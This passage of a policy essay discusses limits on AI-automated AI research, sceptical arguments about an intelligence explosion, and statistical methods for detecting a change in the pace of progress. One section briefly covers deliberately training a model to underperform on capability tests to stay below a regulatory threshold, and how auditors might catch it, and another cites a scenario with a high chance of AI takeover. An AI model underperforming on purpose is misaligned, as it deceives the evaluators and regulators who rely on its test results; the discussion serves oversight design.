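Auditors can't tell how common failures are from finding just one. Seventeen audits would almost certainly turn up at least one failure at a company where 25% of the work would fail, but they would also do so 58% of the time at a company where only 5% would. Auditors would need to do many more audits to tell whether understanding was getting worse.

The evidence that code review is getting worse is indirect. Bodkin and colleagues studied code that developers added to public AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for code with traces of AI use and by 54% for other code. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, but cleaner code would also attract fewer comments, and the leading companies may review code differently.

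No company has tried the audits yet. A pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours of their time, plus 150 hours of company staff time. That is about 7 staff hours per audit, a tiny burden compared with delaying a model by six weeks.

### Limits that depend on the research set-up

Two companies can use the same model for research in very different ways. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and asks which set-ups need stronger safeguards. Suppose engineers at one company ask a model for code, read it and decide which experiments to run. At another, agents choose the experiments, run them and feed the results into the next model's training without any person in between. An age rule treats both companies alike. A limit based on the set-up could leave the first alone and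 require the second to add safeguards or stop, so most of the burden would fall on the most automated projects.

This approach is at an early stage. Jackson directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. In August, the institute's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) announced an $875,000 grant for the work. The institute plans to develop risk thresholds and escalation procedures with companies, evaluators and government safety bodies, but it concedes in its project description that there is "no consensus" on what oversight should look like.

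The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes that governments specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Companies that exceeded a threshold would get incentives to move staff and compute into new AI applications or safety research.

### Limits that bind too early or too late

A limit can bind too early, which delays the benefits of AI and uses up goodwill, or too late to be useful. The AI Futures Project admits that its compute cap would gain most of its extra time while AI was still relatively weak. Extra time is more useful later, when the risks are higher and AI can do more of the safety research. The project's members disagree about whether to impose strict limits today, and their median dates for the full automation of software engineering range from 2027 to 2030. They agree on testing moderate limits now, so that auditors and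 companies have some experience before strict ones are needed.

The project's long-term proposal is to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work would cause an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below, say, 1% a month. This would let a company go faster when it had good evidence of safety. But three companies at 1% a month for 18 months would together create a 42% chance of catastrophe. Lifland and colleagues call the monthly figure enormously high and defend it only by comparison with going at full speed, which their example assumes carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Assessors could also be badly wrong, and a hostile government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. Both problems are smaller with limits on compute or age.

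Laws can also act too late. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the bill. Such a rule brings back the problem that advance limits are meant to avoid, because the government has to prove the danger before it can stop the model.

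### Limits that companies meet in form only

A company could train a model to do badly on tests of AI research so that it stays below a capability threshold. The AI Futures Project replies that auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on such tasks, which should bring out hidden skills, and by using AI to search the company's research records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

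Exemptions are another weak point. Anthropic's waiting period allows safety work, but if most research mixes safety and capabilities, as Lifland and colleagues expect, a company could do much of the research it wanted by calling it safety work. Lifland and colleagues would drop such exemptions from the age rule if companies exploited them. Amodei's wait also applies only to significantly more capable models, which might tempt a company to advance in small steps. An age rule avoids that problem, although a company that keeps training a model could still dispute when the nine months began.

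People can cheat on comprehension audits by rehearsing their answers. To counter this, Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, follow-up questions and a promise that failing won't harm anyone's career, which reduces the temptation to cheat. They are less sure about the auditors, who may depend on the company for income or access. To address that, they would prefer a law that requires audits and doesn't let the company choose the auditors.

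Even a legal requirement can become a formality if the regulator is weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework under which a US government centre would have to evaluate models before release. The centre would not be able to block a release, and a company could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The institute also points out that a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents still has no settled definition of the incidents it covers.

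A deeper doubt is whether any checkable limit captures the danger. Bodkin and colleagues quote an AI researcher from a survey of 25: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. This is a fair objection to relying on one limit. A company might pass every comprehension audit and still go too fast, or obey an age rule and lose track of its own code, but it is much less likely to get around both limits.

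### Rivals that don't comply

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's first essay, and OpenAI has also promised evaluators employee-like access. But Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. Amodei's proposals partly meet this objection, since he wants the limits set in law and checked by outsiders.

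US law would not bind Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project estimates that they are four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted, because they learn so much from US models and algorithms. The US could slow down for part of that year and speed up again if China got too close. It could also improve its security in the meantime, since rivals may steal the models of a country that races ahead with poor security. This argument supports a slowdown of only months, and a longer one would need an international agreement.

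### Choosing the limits and noticing when a company reaches them

Dates and compute records are much easier to check than a change of pace. But someone still has to decide that models should wait nine months rather than three, and the right delay depends on how strong the feedback is and how long safety work takes. Lifland and colleagues would adjust their compute limits by tracking capabilities with a measure such as the ECI, including the scores of unreleased models. Their plan would therefore need much of the same data as the first two views.

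Capability thresholds depend on accurate measurement more than other limits do. Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro was 6.9 points wide, which is about five months of progress at the recent pace. A company and its regulator could spend those five months arguing about whether a model had crossed the threshold. The regulator could avoid this by applying the limit as soon as the top of the range crossed the threshold. Development of some models would then stop months earlier than necessary, but companies would have a reason to help evaluators narrow the range.

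## Fifth view: fast progress may not be a runaway

A nine-month wait or a tight cap on compute would be a serious mistake if no runaway were coming. Supporters of the fifth view expect most alarms to be false, and any real speed-up to fade when something other than research labour runs short. They accept that AI is improving quickly. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects "incredibly rapid" progress by the standards of nearly any other technology, but estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures put the return at 9% and the threshold at 15%, a gap of less than twofold. Sceptics can therefore disagree widely about how far AI is from a runaway.

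### Why unlimited labour may achieve little

The main sceptical argument is that research needs experiments, experiments need chips, and no number of AI researchers can replace them. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A production function with constant elasticity, and with equal weights for labour and experiments, looks like this:

research speed = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × experiment compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

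If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, each input limits what the other can achieve. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square-root rule behind Cotra's example of labour uplift.

A study of US manufacturing estimated σ between labour and machinery at about 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. If the same is true of AI research, a company that gets 1,000 times as much labour with the same chips would do research about five times as fast. The labour term is 1,000^(−0.4), or 0.063. Its average with 1, the term for the unchanged chips, is 0.53, and 0.53^(−2.5) is about 4.9. With unlimited labour, the labour term would fall to zero, and research would be at most 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, times as fast.

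| σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, research that reaches the limit continues as fast as the supply of chips allows, which could still be very fast.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) calculate how σ affects whether a runaway can happen on a fixed stock of chips, once AI can fully replace human researchers. In the notation of the third view, β ends up at λ − b if σ is above 1, at λα − b if σ is 1, and at −b if σ is below 1. With their values of λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and b = 0.25, β is 0.35, 0.05 or −0.25, so each doubling of efficiency would take 22% less time than the last, 3% less, or 19% more. If σ is below 1, a runaway would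 require new ideas to get easier to find as research advances. Human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from what the AI companies OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024, using 27 yearly observations. They inferred σ from how much compute per employee changes when wages rise relative to the price of compute. A company that can replace researchers with compute should respond by buying a lot more compute for each employee.

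The first version measures raw computing power and estimates σ at 2.58. On that estimate, when wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises sixfold, so labour and compute replace each other easily. The second version measures how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and estimates σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

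The two versions disagree because raw computing became much cheaper relative to wages while full-size experiments became more expensive. For example, if the price of computing falls to a tenth but the largest models need 1,000 times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs 100 times more. The companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If they wanted raw computing, they appear to have replaced labor with compute as it became cheaper, but if they wanted full-size experiments, they appear to have paid more for something labor couldn't replace.

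Neither estimate deserves much weight. The headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it did.

A company could get a much better answer by randomly giving some research teams more labour and others more compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider this expensive and suggest cutting the cost by using AI labour instead of human labour. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill also argue that experiments are now the best way forward, because the debate relies on weaker data than most people realise.

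### Better algorithms make experiments cheaper

Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. If efficiency doubles both the AI workforce and the number of experiments, research input doubles whatever σ is, even if labour and experiments can't replace each other at all. β is then λ − b, or 0.35 with the values above.

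A sceptic can answer that useful experiments have to keep up with frontier models. If a realistic test always takes 1% of a company's compute, better algorithms make each test more advanced but don't allow more tests. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn from smaller and smaller experiments. This is possible, but the Transformer's advantage over an older design grew with scale, so researchers who rely on small experiments can badly underrate a good idea.

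Davidson's other reply is stronger. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. That is hard to explain if σ is close to zero and only near-frontier experiments contribute to algorithmic progress.

Davidson also distrusts the manufacturing figures because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to machinery varied only about twofold, and because they measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter or faster. A commenter on the article adds that the formula treats both inputs alike, so a low σ would also mean that extra compute alone could never have helped much. Yet compute for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, far more than research labour.

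Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which means a σ between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of compute would do little to slow an acceleration early on but might stop it later. The table shows that this limit would be hard to notice in time. Ten times the labour makes research 2.8 times as fast if ρ is −0.2, where there is a ceiling on speed, and 3.2 times as fast if ρ is 0, where there is none.

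### One-off gains

Progress can also speed up when developers scale up a new training method that started small. Suppose a company's total training compute triples every year, and it raises reinforcement learning's share from 0.5% to 5% and then to 50% over two years. Compute for reinforcement learning grows 30-fold in each of those years. After that, the share can at most double, so growth soon falls back to threefold a year. If every tripling of reinforcement learning compute adds the same number of points to a capability score, the method adds about three times as many points a year during those two years as it does later.

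This probably describes much of the 2024 break, which Epoch AI links to reasoning models. Salvaggio also attributes more recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, and doubts that these gains extend to the other skills research needs. *METR Time Horizons* mentions another possible temporary boost, the growing amount of computing power models use during a task.

AI's own contribution can run out in the same way. Besides the parts of training that AI can't improve, Cunningham and colleagues point to natural ceilings in their note for METR. If a piece of software already gets 50% of the theoretical maximum out of a chip, even a brilliant AI engineer can only double its speed. But they say the evidence for any particular reason to expect a fade is not overwhelming.

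Four kinds of data would help to separate a one-off gain from feedback:

- how much compute each model's reinforcement learning used, since a one-off burst should end soon after that share levels off
- when each company adopted the method, compared with when its researchers got much better AI tools
- the results of retraining older models with the new method but without any other improvements, which would show how much of the gain comes from the method
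- how long it takes to find the next method, and how much of the work AI did

The last one matters because a run of one-off gains can look just like steady acceleration. If people find a new method every two years, each burst of progress fades before the next. But if AI helps to find one every year, then every six months, the feedback is itself producing the one-off gains. Companies publish little about this, and Cunningham and colleagues note that the relationship between reinforcement-learning compute and results remains largely unpublished.

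### Has discovery sped up outside the AI companies?

If AI were transforming research, public discoveries should be arriving faster too. For METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush gathered every public series of discoveries they could find in cyber security, mathematics and algorithms, and looked for a change of slope around January 2026. They used AI agents to collect and analyse the data, and warn that some mistakes probably remain.

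Cyber security showed a sharp acceleration. The table gives the number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) in four sets of software. cURL transfers data between computers, and OpenSSL encrypts it.

| Software | In 2025 | In 2026 so far | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share marked as found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
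| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

Not all of this is a gain in ability. Companies have spent heavily on the search, and Anthropic alone said it would donate up to $100 million worth of AI use to find and fix flaws. Overall, serious flaws increased less than minor ones. The security company VulnCheck found that the number of flaws that attackers were known to have used rose by 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 45% for all disclosed flaws. Attacks often come months after disclosure, though, so that gap may shrink.

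Mathematics had sped up somewhat, but the change was harder to measure. The number of combinatorics papers posted each month to a leading preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. METR therefore also checked lists of problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. In 2026, AI had helped to solve the Jacobian conjecture, from Stephen Smale's list, and one problem and half of another from Ben Green's list of 100. Solutions to Paul Erdős's much longer list of problems also became more frequent, but their dates are unreliable, and the rise began in 2024 for reasons METR could not explain.

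Progress in algorithms showed no clear acceleration in any of seven data series. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign that the rate is changing. In a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI had made five contributions, which together accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. An AI system set the speed record for training an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, cutting the previous time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before.

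This is the sceptics' best public evidence, because improving algorithms is much closer to AI research than finding security flaws is. But a shortage of compute can't explain the results of a contest where each attempt takes about two seconds. Some of these problems may be near their limits, or few people may have spent much on them. Companies may also be keeping their best discoveries secret. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped make text generation more than 15% more efficient, and that gain wouldn't have appeared in any public series. Anthropic has deliberately made its public Claude Fable 5 model less useful for developing frontier AI, so outsiders may not be able to reproduce what its staff can do.

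AI's progress in mathematics continued after METR's study and has changed at least one doubter's mind. Patel previously thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months, because of its progress in fields with checkable answers.

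The mathematical results show that AI can do more than rearrange what people already knew. They are weaker evidence about a runaway, because a computer can check a proof easily, whereas testing an idea for training a large model may require an enormous experiment. They also show how fast a field can change once AI becomes good enough, so a series that stayed flat up to August is little reassurance about the following year.

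### Erdil's forecast

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is among the best-known sceptics of a runaway driven by software alone. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, recorded with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Erdil puts the chance of such a runaway within three years at 10% to 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil guessed about 2045 for a slightly different milestone, an AI that could do everything a remote worker does.

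Better AI may well use a fixed pool of chips and data more efficiently, but a runaway needs these gains to continue through many tenfold improvements, and Erdil sees too little evidence that they would. Kokotajlo puts the chance that they would above 50%. He thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and expects today's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear quickly after that.

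Both agree that their probabilities do not differ hugely and that society needs a plan either way. Davidson gave a similar range in 2025, a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Even a leading sceptic's forecast of a 10% to 20% chance of a runaway is far too high to justify ignoring the indicators, although most alarms could still be false.

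### Friction and commercial motives

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that models will become central to AI development but expects friction to cancel much of the benefit. As a company adds agents and compute, more of the agents' work is wasted or repeats other agents' work. One reason, according to Salvaggio, is that the agents are copies of the same model, so a thousand of them don't produce a thousand different ideas.

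Salvaggio also distrusts talk of self-improvement because of who benefits from it. In its study, METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. The study came out the same month that Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company about to sell shares gains if investors believe its product is about to improve itself.

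This is a good reason to want the evidence made public, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Anthropic says that full self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, which is not the most exciting story it could tell investors. Claims of a runaway also make regulation more likely, and that could slow the company down.

### What should change the sceptics' minds

Each of these positions makes a prediction that could fail. The table gives an observation that should move the people who hold it.

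| Reason to doubt a runaway | Held by | What should change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments are scarce and irreplaceable | Supporters of Whitfill and Wu's second estimate | Teams with far more AI labour but no extra compute make much faster progress on large models |
| The gains are one-off | Salvaggio, about coding and mathematics | The pace keeps rising after reinforcement learning's share of compute levels off, including on tasks without checkable answers |
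| Friction grows with scale | Interconnects | A company runs ten times as many agents and each still contributes about as much |
| The loop is 5 to 10 times too weak | Naam | Company data on spending and efficiency put the strength of the feedback close to the critical value |
| The loop will fizzle out early | Erdil | Efficiency rises through several tenfold improvements on the same chips, each faster than the last |

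Kokotajlo should become more sceptical if a company fully automates its research and its pace barely changes over the following year. The evidence that ought to convince Erdil would come dangerously late, after efficiency had risen at least a hundredfold. Researchers could run a trial now that varies labour and compute separately, and its result would bear on both forecasts before either came true.

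## How soon statistics can detect a change of pace

Believers and sceptics will have to judge any change of pace from the same short, noisy series of measurements. One high score is weak evidence, but waiting for a long run of them leaves less time to respond. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1920s, when manufacturers wanted to know quickly when a production line had gone wrong. Their methods, known as sequential detection, suit measurements that arrive one at a time. After each measurement, the user either raises an alarm or waits for the next.

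The earliest method, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm as soon as one reading is extreme enough. It uses only the latest reading, so it catches big jumps but is slow to detect small, lasting changes. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) simulates such a small change, in which the average reading rises from 0 to 0.1 after 500 readings. The standard deviation, or typical distance of a reading from the average, is 1, so nobody could see the change by looking at the readings. A method that adds up evidence over time detected it after 60 more readings, though with half the alarm threshold it would have raised a false alarm at the 112th reading. Sixty readings take one second at 60 readings a second, two months at one a day, and five years at one a month.

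### Page's CUSUM

The method that adds up evidence is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. The user has to specify the normal pace, the faster pace to watch for and the amount of noise. The procedure is then:

1. Start a running total, W, at zero.
2. Give each new reading a score, which is the natural logarithm of its probability at the faster pace divided by its probability at the normal pace.
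3. Add the score to W. If the result is below zero, reset W to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when W reaches a threshold.

In one line:

W = max(0, previous W + score)

Suppose an index normally gains 1.3 points a month, with bell-curve noise that has a standard deviation of 2 points, and someone is watching for a doubling to 2.6. The score is 0.325 × (gain − 1.95). The 1.95 is halfway between the two paces, so a gain above it is evidence of a change and a gain below it is evidence against one. The 0.325 is the difference between the paces divided by the square of the standard deviation, 1.3 ÷ 2².

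| Month | Gain | Score | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.47 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.34 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 0.86 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.28 | 1.30 |
| 6 | −0.4 | −0.76 | 0.54 |

The fourth month's gain was more than three times the normal pace, yet it moved W by less than 1. A typical threshold for this index would be nearly 5, so W is not close to triggering an alarm.

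The average score is −0.21 at the normal pace and +0.21 after a doubling. Without the reset to zero, W would fall to about −25 over ten years at the normal pace, and after a doubling it would take another ten years to return to zero.

### The Shiryaev–Roberts method

CUSUM in effect picks the most likely month for the change and counts the evidence since then. The Shiryaev–Roberts method, which dates from the 1960s, adds up the evidence for every possible month instead. Its total, R, starts at zero and follows this rule:

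R = (1 + previous R) × e^score

To allow one false alarm in ten years, or 120 months, the user sets the threshold at 120. As long as nothing has changed, e^score averages exactly 1, so R grows by an average of 1 a month and takes at least 120 months, on average, to reach 120. The same argument gives CUSUM a threshold of ln 120, or 4.79, because R has always reached 120 by the time W reaches 4.79.

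According to *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009), CUSUM has the shorter detection delay if the change comes at the worst possible moment, while Shiryaev–Roberts does better on a measure that averages over when the change might come.

### Changes of unknown size

Both methods assume that the user knows the new pace in advance, which nobody watching AI research does. The generalised likelihood ratio method tries every possible starting month and every possible new pace, and uses the combination that fits best. With bell-curve noise, the evidence for a change that began *m* months ago is:

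evidence = (total excess over the last m months)² / (2 × noise² × m)

The excess is the gain above the normal pace. If an index with noise of 2 has gained 12 points more than normal over nine months, the evidence is 144 / (2 × 4 × 9), or 2. The user repeats this for every *m* and compares the largest result with the threshold.

When the size and date of the change are both left free, random noise is more likely to look like a change, so the threshold has to be somewhat higher to keep the same rate of false alarms. The calculation also gets longer with each new reading, so in practice users often look back only over a limited window. Xie and colleagues describe an alternative that takes a weighted average over the possible new paces instead of choosing the one that fits best. It would suit someone who thinks a doubling is much more likely than a tenfold jump.

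### Lorden's limit on the delay

In 1971 Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, worked out how fast any such method can be. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, give the result:

delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / information per reading

The delay is an average, for a change that comes at the worst moment. Information per reading means the average score after the change. With bell-curve noise, it is:

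information = (change in pace)² / (2 × noise²)

Lorden proved that CUSUM achieves this delay, and that no other method can do better as false alarms become very rare.

The square in the second formula makes small accelerations hard to detect. If a doubling of pace takes 23 months to detect, a 50% acceleration takes four times as long, about seven and a half years, while a fourfold acceleration takes two and a half months. The noise is also squared, so halving it cuts the delay to a quarter.

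The delay in detecting a change grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so making false alarms much rarer adds relatively little delay. In the same example, the delay is 23 months if one false alarm is allowed every ten years. Allowing only one every hundred years adds 11 months, while allowing one a year cuts the delay to 12 months.

A strong prior belief that the pace will change speeds up detection only modestly. Shiryaev also devised a version of the method that starts from a probability that the change will come in any given month. Someone who sets that probability at 5%, which implies a 46% chance of a doubling within a year, would detect the doubling only about a fifth sooner for the same risk of a false alarm.

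### A worked example

In an illustrative example with realistic numbers, an index rises by 1.3 points a month, as the Epoch Capabilities Index has since 2024, and then speeds up to 2.6. The noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, roughly what Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro implies. The user allows one false alarm in ten years of monthly readings, or 120 readings, so the logarithm is ln 120, or 4.79.

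The answer depends heavily on where the noise comes from. Suppose first that it comes from progress itself, because researchers have good months and bad months. A lucky month then raises the index permanently, and the user can judge the pace only from each month's gain:

- information per month = 1.3² / (2 × 2²) = 1.69 / 8 = 0.211
- delay = 4.79 / 0.211 = about 23 months

Now suppose that progress is smooth and all the noise is measurement error around a trend the user already knows. An error in one month doesn't carry over to the next, but the index keeps rising further above its old trend. The gap is 1.3 points after one month at the new pace, 2.6 after two and 3.9 after three, and the information in each reading grows with the square of the gap.

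*Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extends Lorden's result to signals that change over time in this way. For these signals, the delay is the time the accumulated information takes to reach the same logarithm, 4.79.

| Months since the change | Gap from the old trend | Information that month | Total so far | Total so far with half the noise |
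|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 4.23 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 1.90 | 2.96 | 11.83 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 3.38 | 6.34 | 25.35 |

The total passes 4.79 in the fourth month, or in the third if the noise is half as large. If the noise is in the monthly gains, halving it raises the information to 1.69 / 2 = 0.845 a month and cuts the delay to 4.79 / 0.845, or about 6 months.

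| Source of the noise | Delay with noise of 2 | Delay with noise of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each month's gain | 23 months | 6 months |
| Measurement error around a known trend | 4 months | 3 months |

In this example, Lorden's approximation overestimates the detection delay when the noise is in the gains. Liang and colleagues give a more exact version that subtracts a constant from the logarithm, which makes a big difference when the logarithm is as small as 4.79. By a standard approximation, a threshold of 4.79 would cause a false alarm only about once a century. Lowering the threshold until false alarms came once in ten years would allow a user to detect the doubling in about a year, which is still three times the delay for measurement error.

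Real indices contain both kinds of noise. Epoch AI's wide ranges for individual models reflect measurement error, while the jump to Claude Mythos Preview was probably a real gain that arrived all at once. Nobody has published a breakdown of the two kinds for the ECI, so the delay in detecting a doubling of pace could plausibly be from a few months to a year or two, even before allowing for the complications the example leaves out.

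### Why the delay would be longer in practice

The example assumes that the user knows the normal pace exactly. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the pace since the 2024 break runs from 13 to 18 points a year. Suppose the user assumes 15.5 and the true pace is 18. The gap between the index and the assumed trend then grows by 0.2 points a month, and a test for accelerations of any size would raise a false alarm after about 14 months. To avoid this, the test has to allow for a range of normal paces, which makes each high reading weaker evidence of acceleration.

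A gradual change also takes longer to detect. If the pace climbs steadily from 1.3 to 2.6 over a year instead of doubling overnight, the delay rises from 23 months to 30 if the noise is in the gains, and from 4 months to 9 if it is measurement error. Self-sustaining acceleration would probably start gradually. Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break, and that detecting them would then require other methods.

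A third problem is that a model sets a record on the ECI only about once every three months. With readings every three months rather than every month, detecting the change in the measurement-error example takes 6 months instead of 4, and longer if the change comes just after a release. Using only record-setting models also discards evidence about the pace. In December 2025, Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Flash at 152.9 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. Neither counted towards the frontier trend because both were just below Gemini 3 Pro's record of 154.0.

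Errors in different models' scores are also correlated, because models from different companies are tested on many of the same benchmarks. If one benchmark overstates the ability of every model trained in a certain way, ten such models provide much less evidence than ten independent measurements would. All these delays start only when the change begins to affect the index.

A change of pace can be much easier to detect in an epidemic. Liang and colleagues applied a generalised likelihood ratio test to daily COVID-19 cases in Wayne County in Michigan, New York City, and Hamilton County in Ohio. They started on 15 June 2021, when cases were roughly flat, and estimated the normal level from only the previous 20 days. The test, set to allow one false alarm in a thousand days, clearly signalled a new wave in all three places around late July. Its statistic stayed near zero before the wave and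 then rose almost vertically. A runaway should also produce a signal that keeps growing and eventually becomes unmistakable. But the epidemiologists had a level baseline and a new count every day, whereas 20 record-setting models take nearly five years to appear.

Liang and colleagues also analysed changes that fade, which take much longer to detect. If the evidence fades too quickly, their guarantee of detection no longer holds. The one-off gains that sceptics expect could therefore end before anyone detected them, but missing them would matter little for a system meant to detect runaway acceleration.

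### The simulated test on AI benchmarks

Ho and colleagues tested detection on simulated models and benchmarks, for which they knew exactly when progress had sped up. In their example settings, about 600 models appear at random over a decade. Their capability rises in a straight line until the start of 2027 and then faster. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in the paper's units, or roughly 1.2 points on the public index. The difficulty of the 30 benchmarks rises at a steady rate throughout.

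Each invented model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the simulation discards scores below 5% or above 95%. It estimates each model's capability from the remaining scores alone, then fits two joined lines to the frontier models, as in the analysis of the 2024 break. To detect a doubling, it raises an alarm if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first.

Ho and colleagues varied the size of the acceleration, the amount of noise and the share of models that sped up. With moderate noise and every model speeding up, the program detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise made the most difference. When it rose from half to four times the baseline level, detection took 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did, though an appendix gives the smaller share as 10%. This effect was modest,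 probably because the program tracks the frontier, which the models that speed up soon dominate.

The program detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a doubling. Lorden's formula implies a large difference if the noise is in the gains, but the simulated noise is scatter around a fixed trend, which corresponds to measurement error. With that kind of noise, even a doubling is quick to detect, so a larger acceleration saves little time. Most of the delay may therefore come from waiting for enough new frontier models.

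The result's weakness is its rate of false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, the program still reported acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If someone applied the test to 100 periods, 10 of which contained a real doubling, and it caught all 10, it would also raise about 34 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. Epoch AI's summary for general readers includes the two-to-three-month figure but not the false alarms.

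Any rule that compares two slopes has this problem when the second line is short. Take the index from the worked example, with measurement error of 2 and a steady pace of 1.3. A line fitted to four monthly readings will have a slope of 2.6 or more about 7% of the time by chance. The program also searches for the break that fits best, which makes such chance results much more likely. CUSUM is less vulnerable because its threshold depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the size of the apparent change, so a steep slope based on three noisy points isn't enough to raise an alarm.

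Ho and colleagues call their method "fairly *ad hoc*" and suggest replacing it with methods from research on time series and sequential testing. In the meantime, they recommend using it alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. The method can probably be improved a lot. With noise of 1.2 points, one reading a month and a known trend, the formula for measurement error also gives a delay of about three months for a doubling, but with only one false alarm in ten years. The comparison favors the formula, since the program had to estimate the trend, but it still suggests that most of the false alarms come from the rule and not from the data.

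The simulation's example settings imply about 60 models a year, compared with about 37 in Epoch AI's data for the real index. The simulated models also appeared at random times, while companies decide whether and when to release real ones.

### Testing for explosive growth

Detecting a higher pace is not the same as detecting a pace that keeps rising. Economists face a similar problem with asset prices, where a price may rise quickly for good reasons or because buyers are reacting to the rise itself. Three of them, Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu, developed a test for such bubbles that fits this equation:

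change in price = a + δ × previous price + noise

If δ is zero, the next change doesn't depend on the current price. If δ is above zero, growth is explosive, meaning that a higher price tends to rise faster. With δ at 0.02 and *a* at zero, a price of 100 tends to rise by 2 in the next month and a price of 200 by 4.

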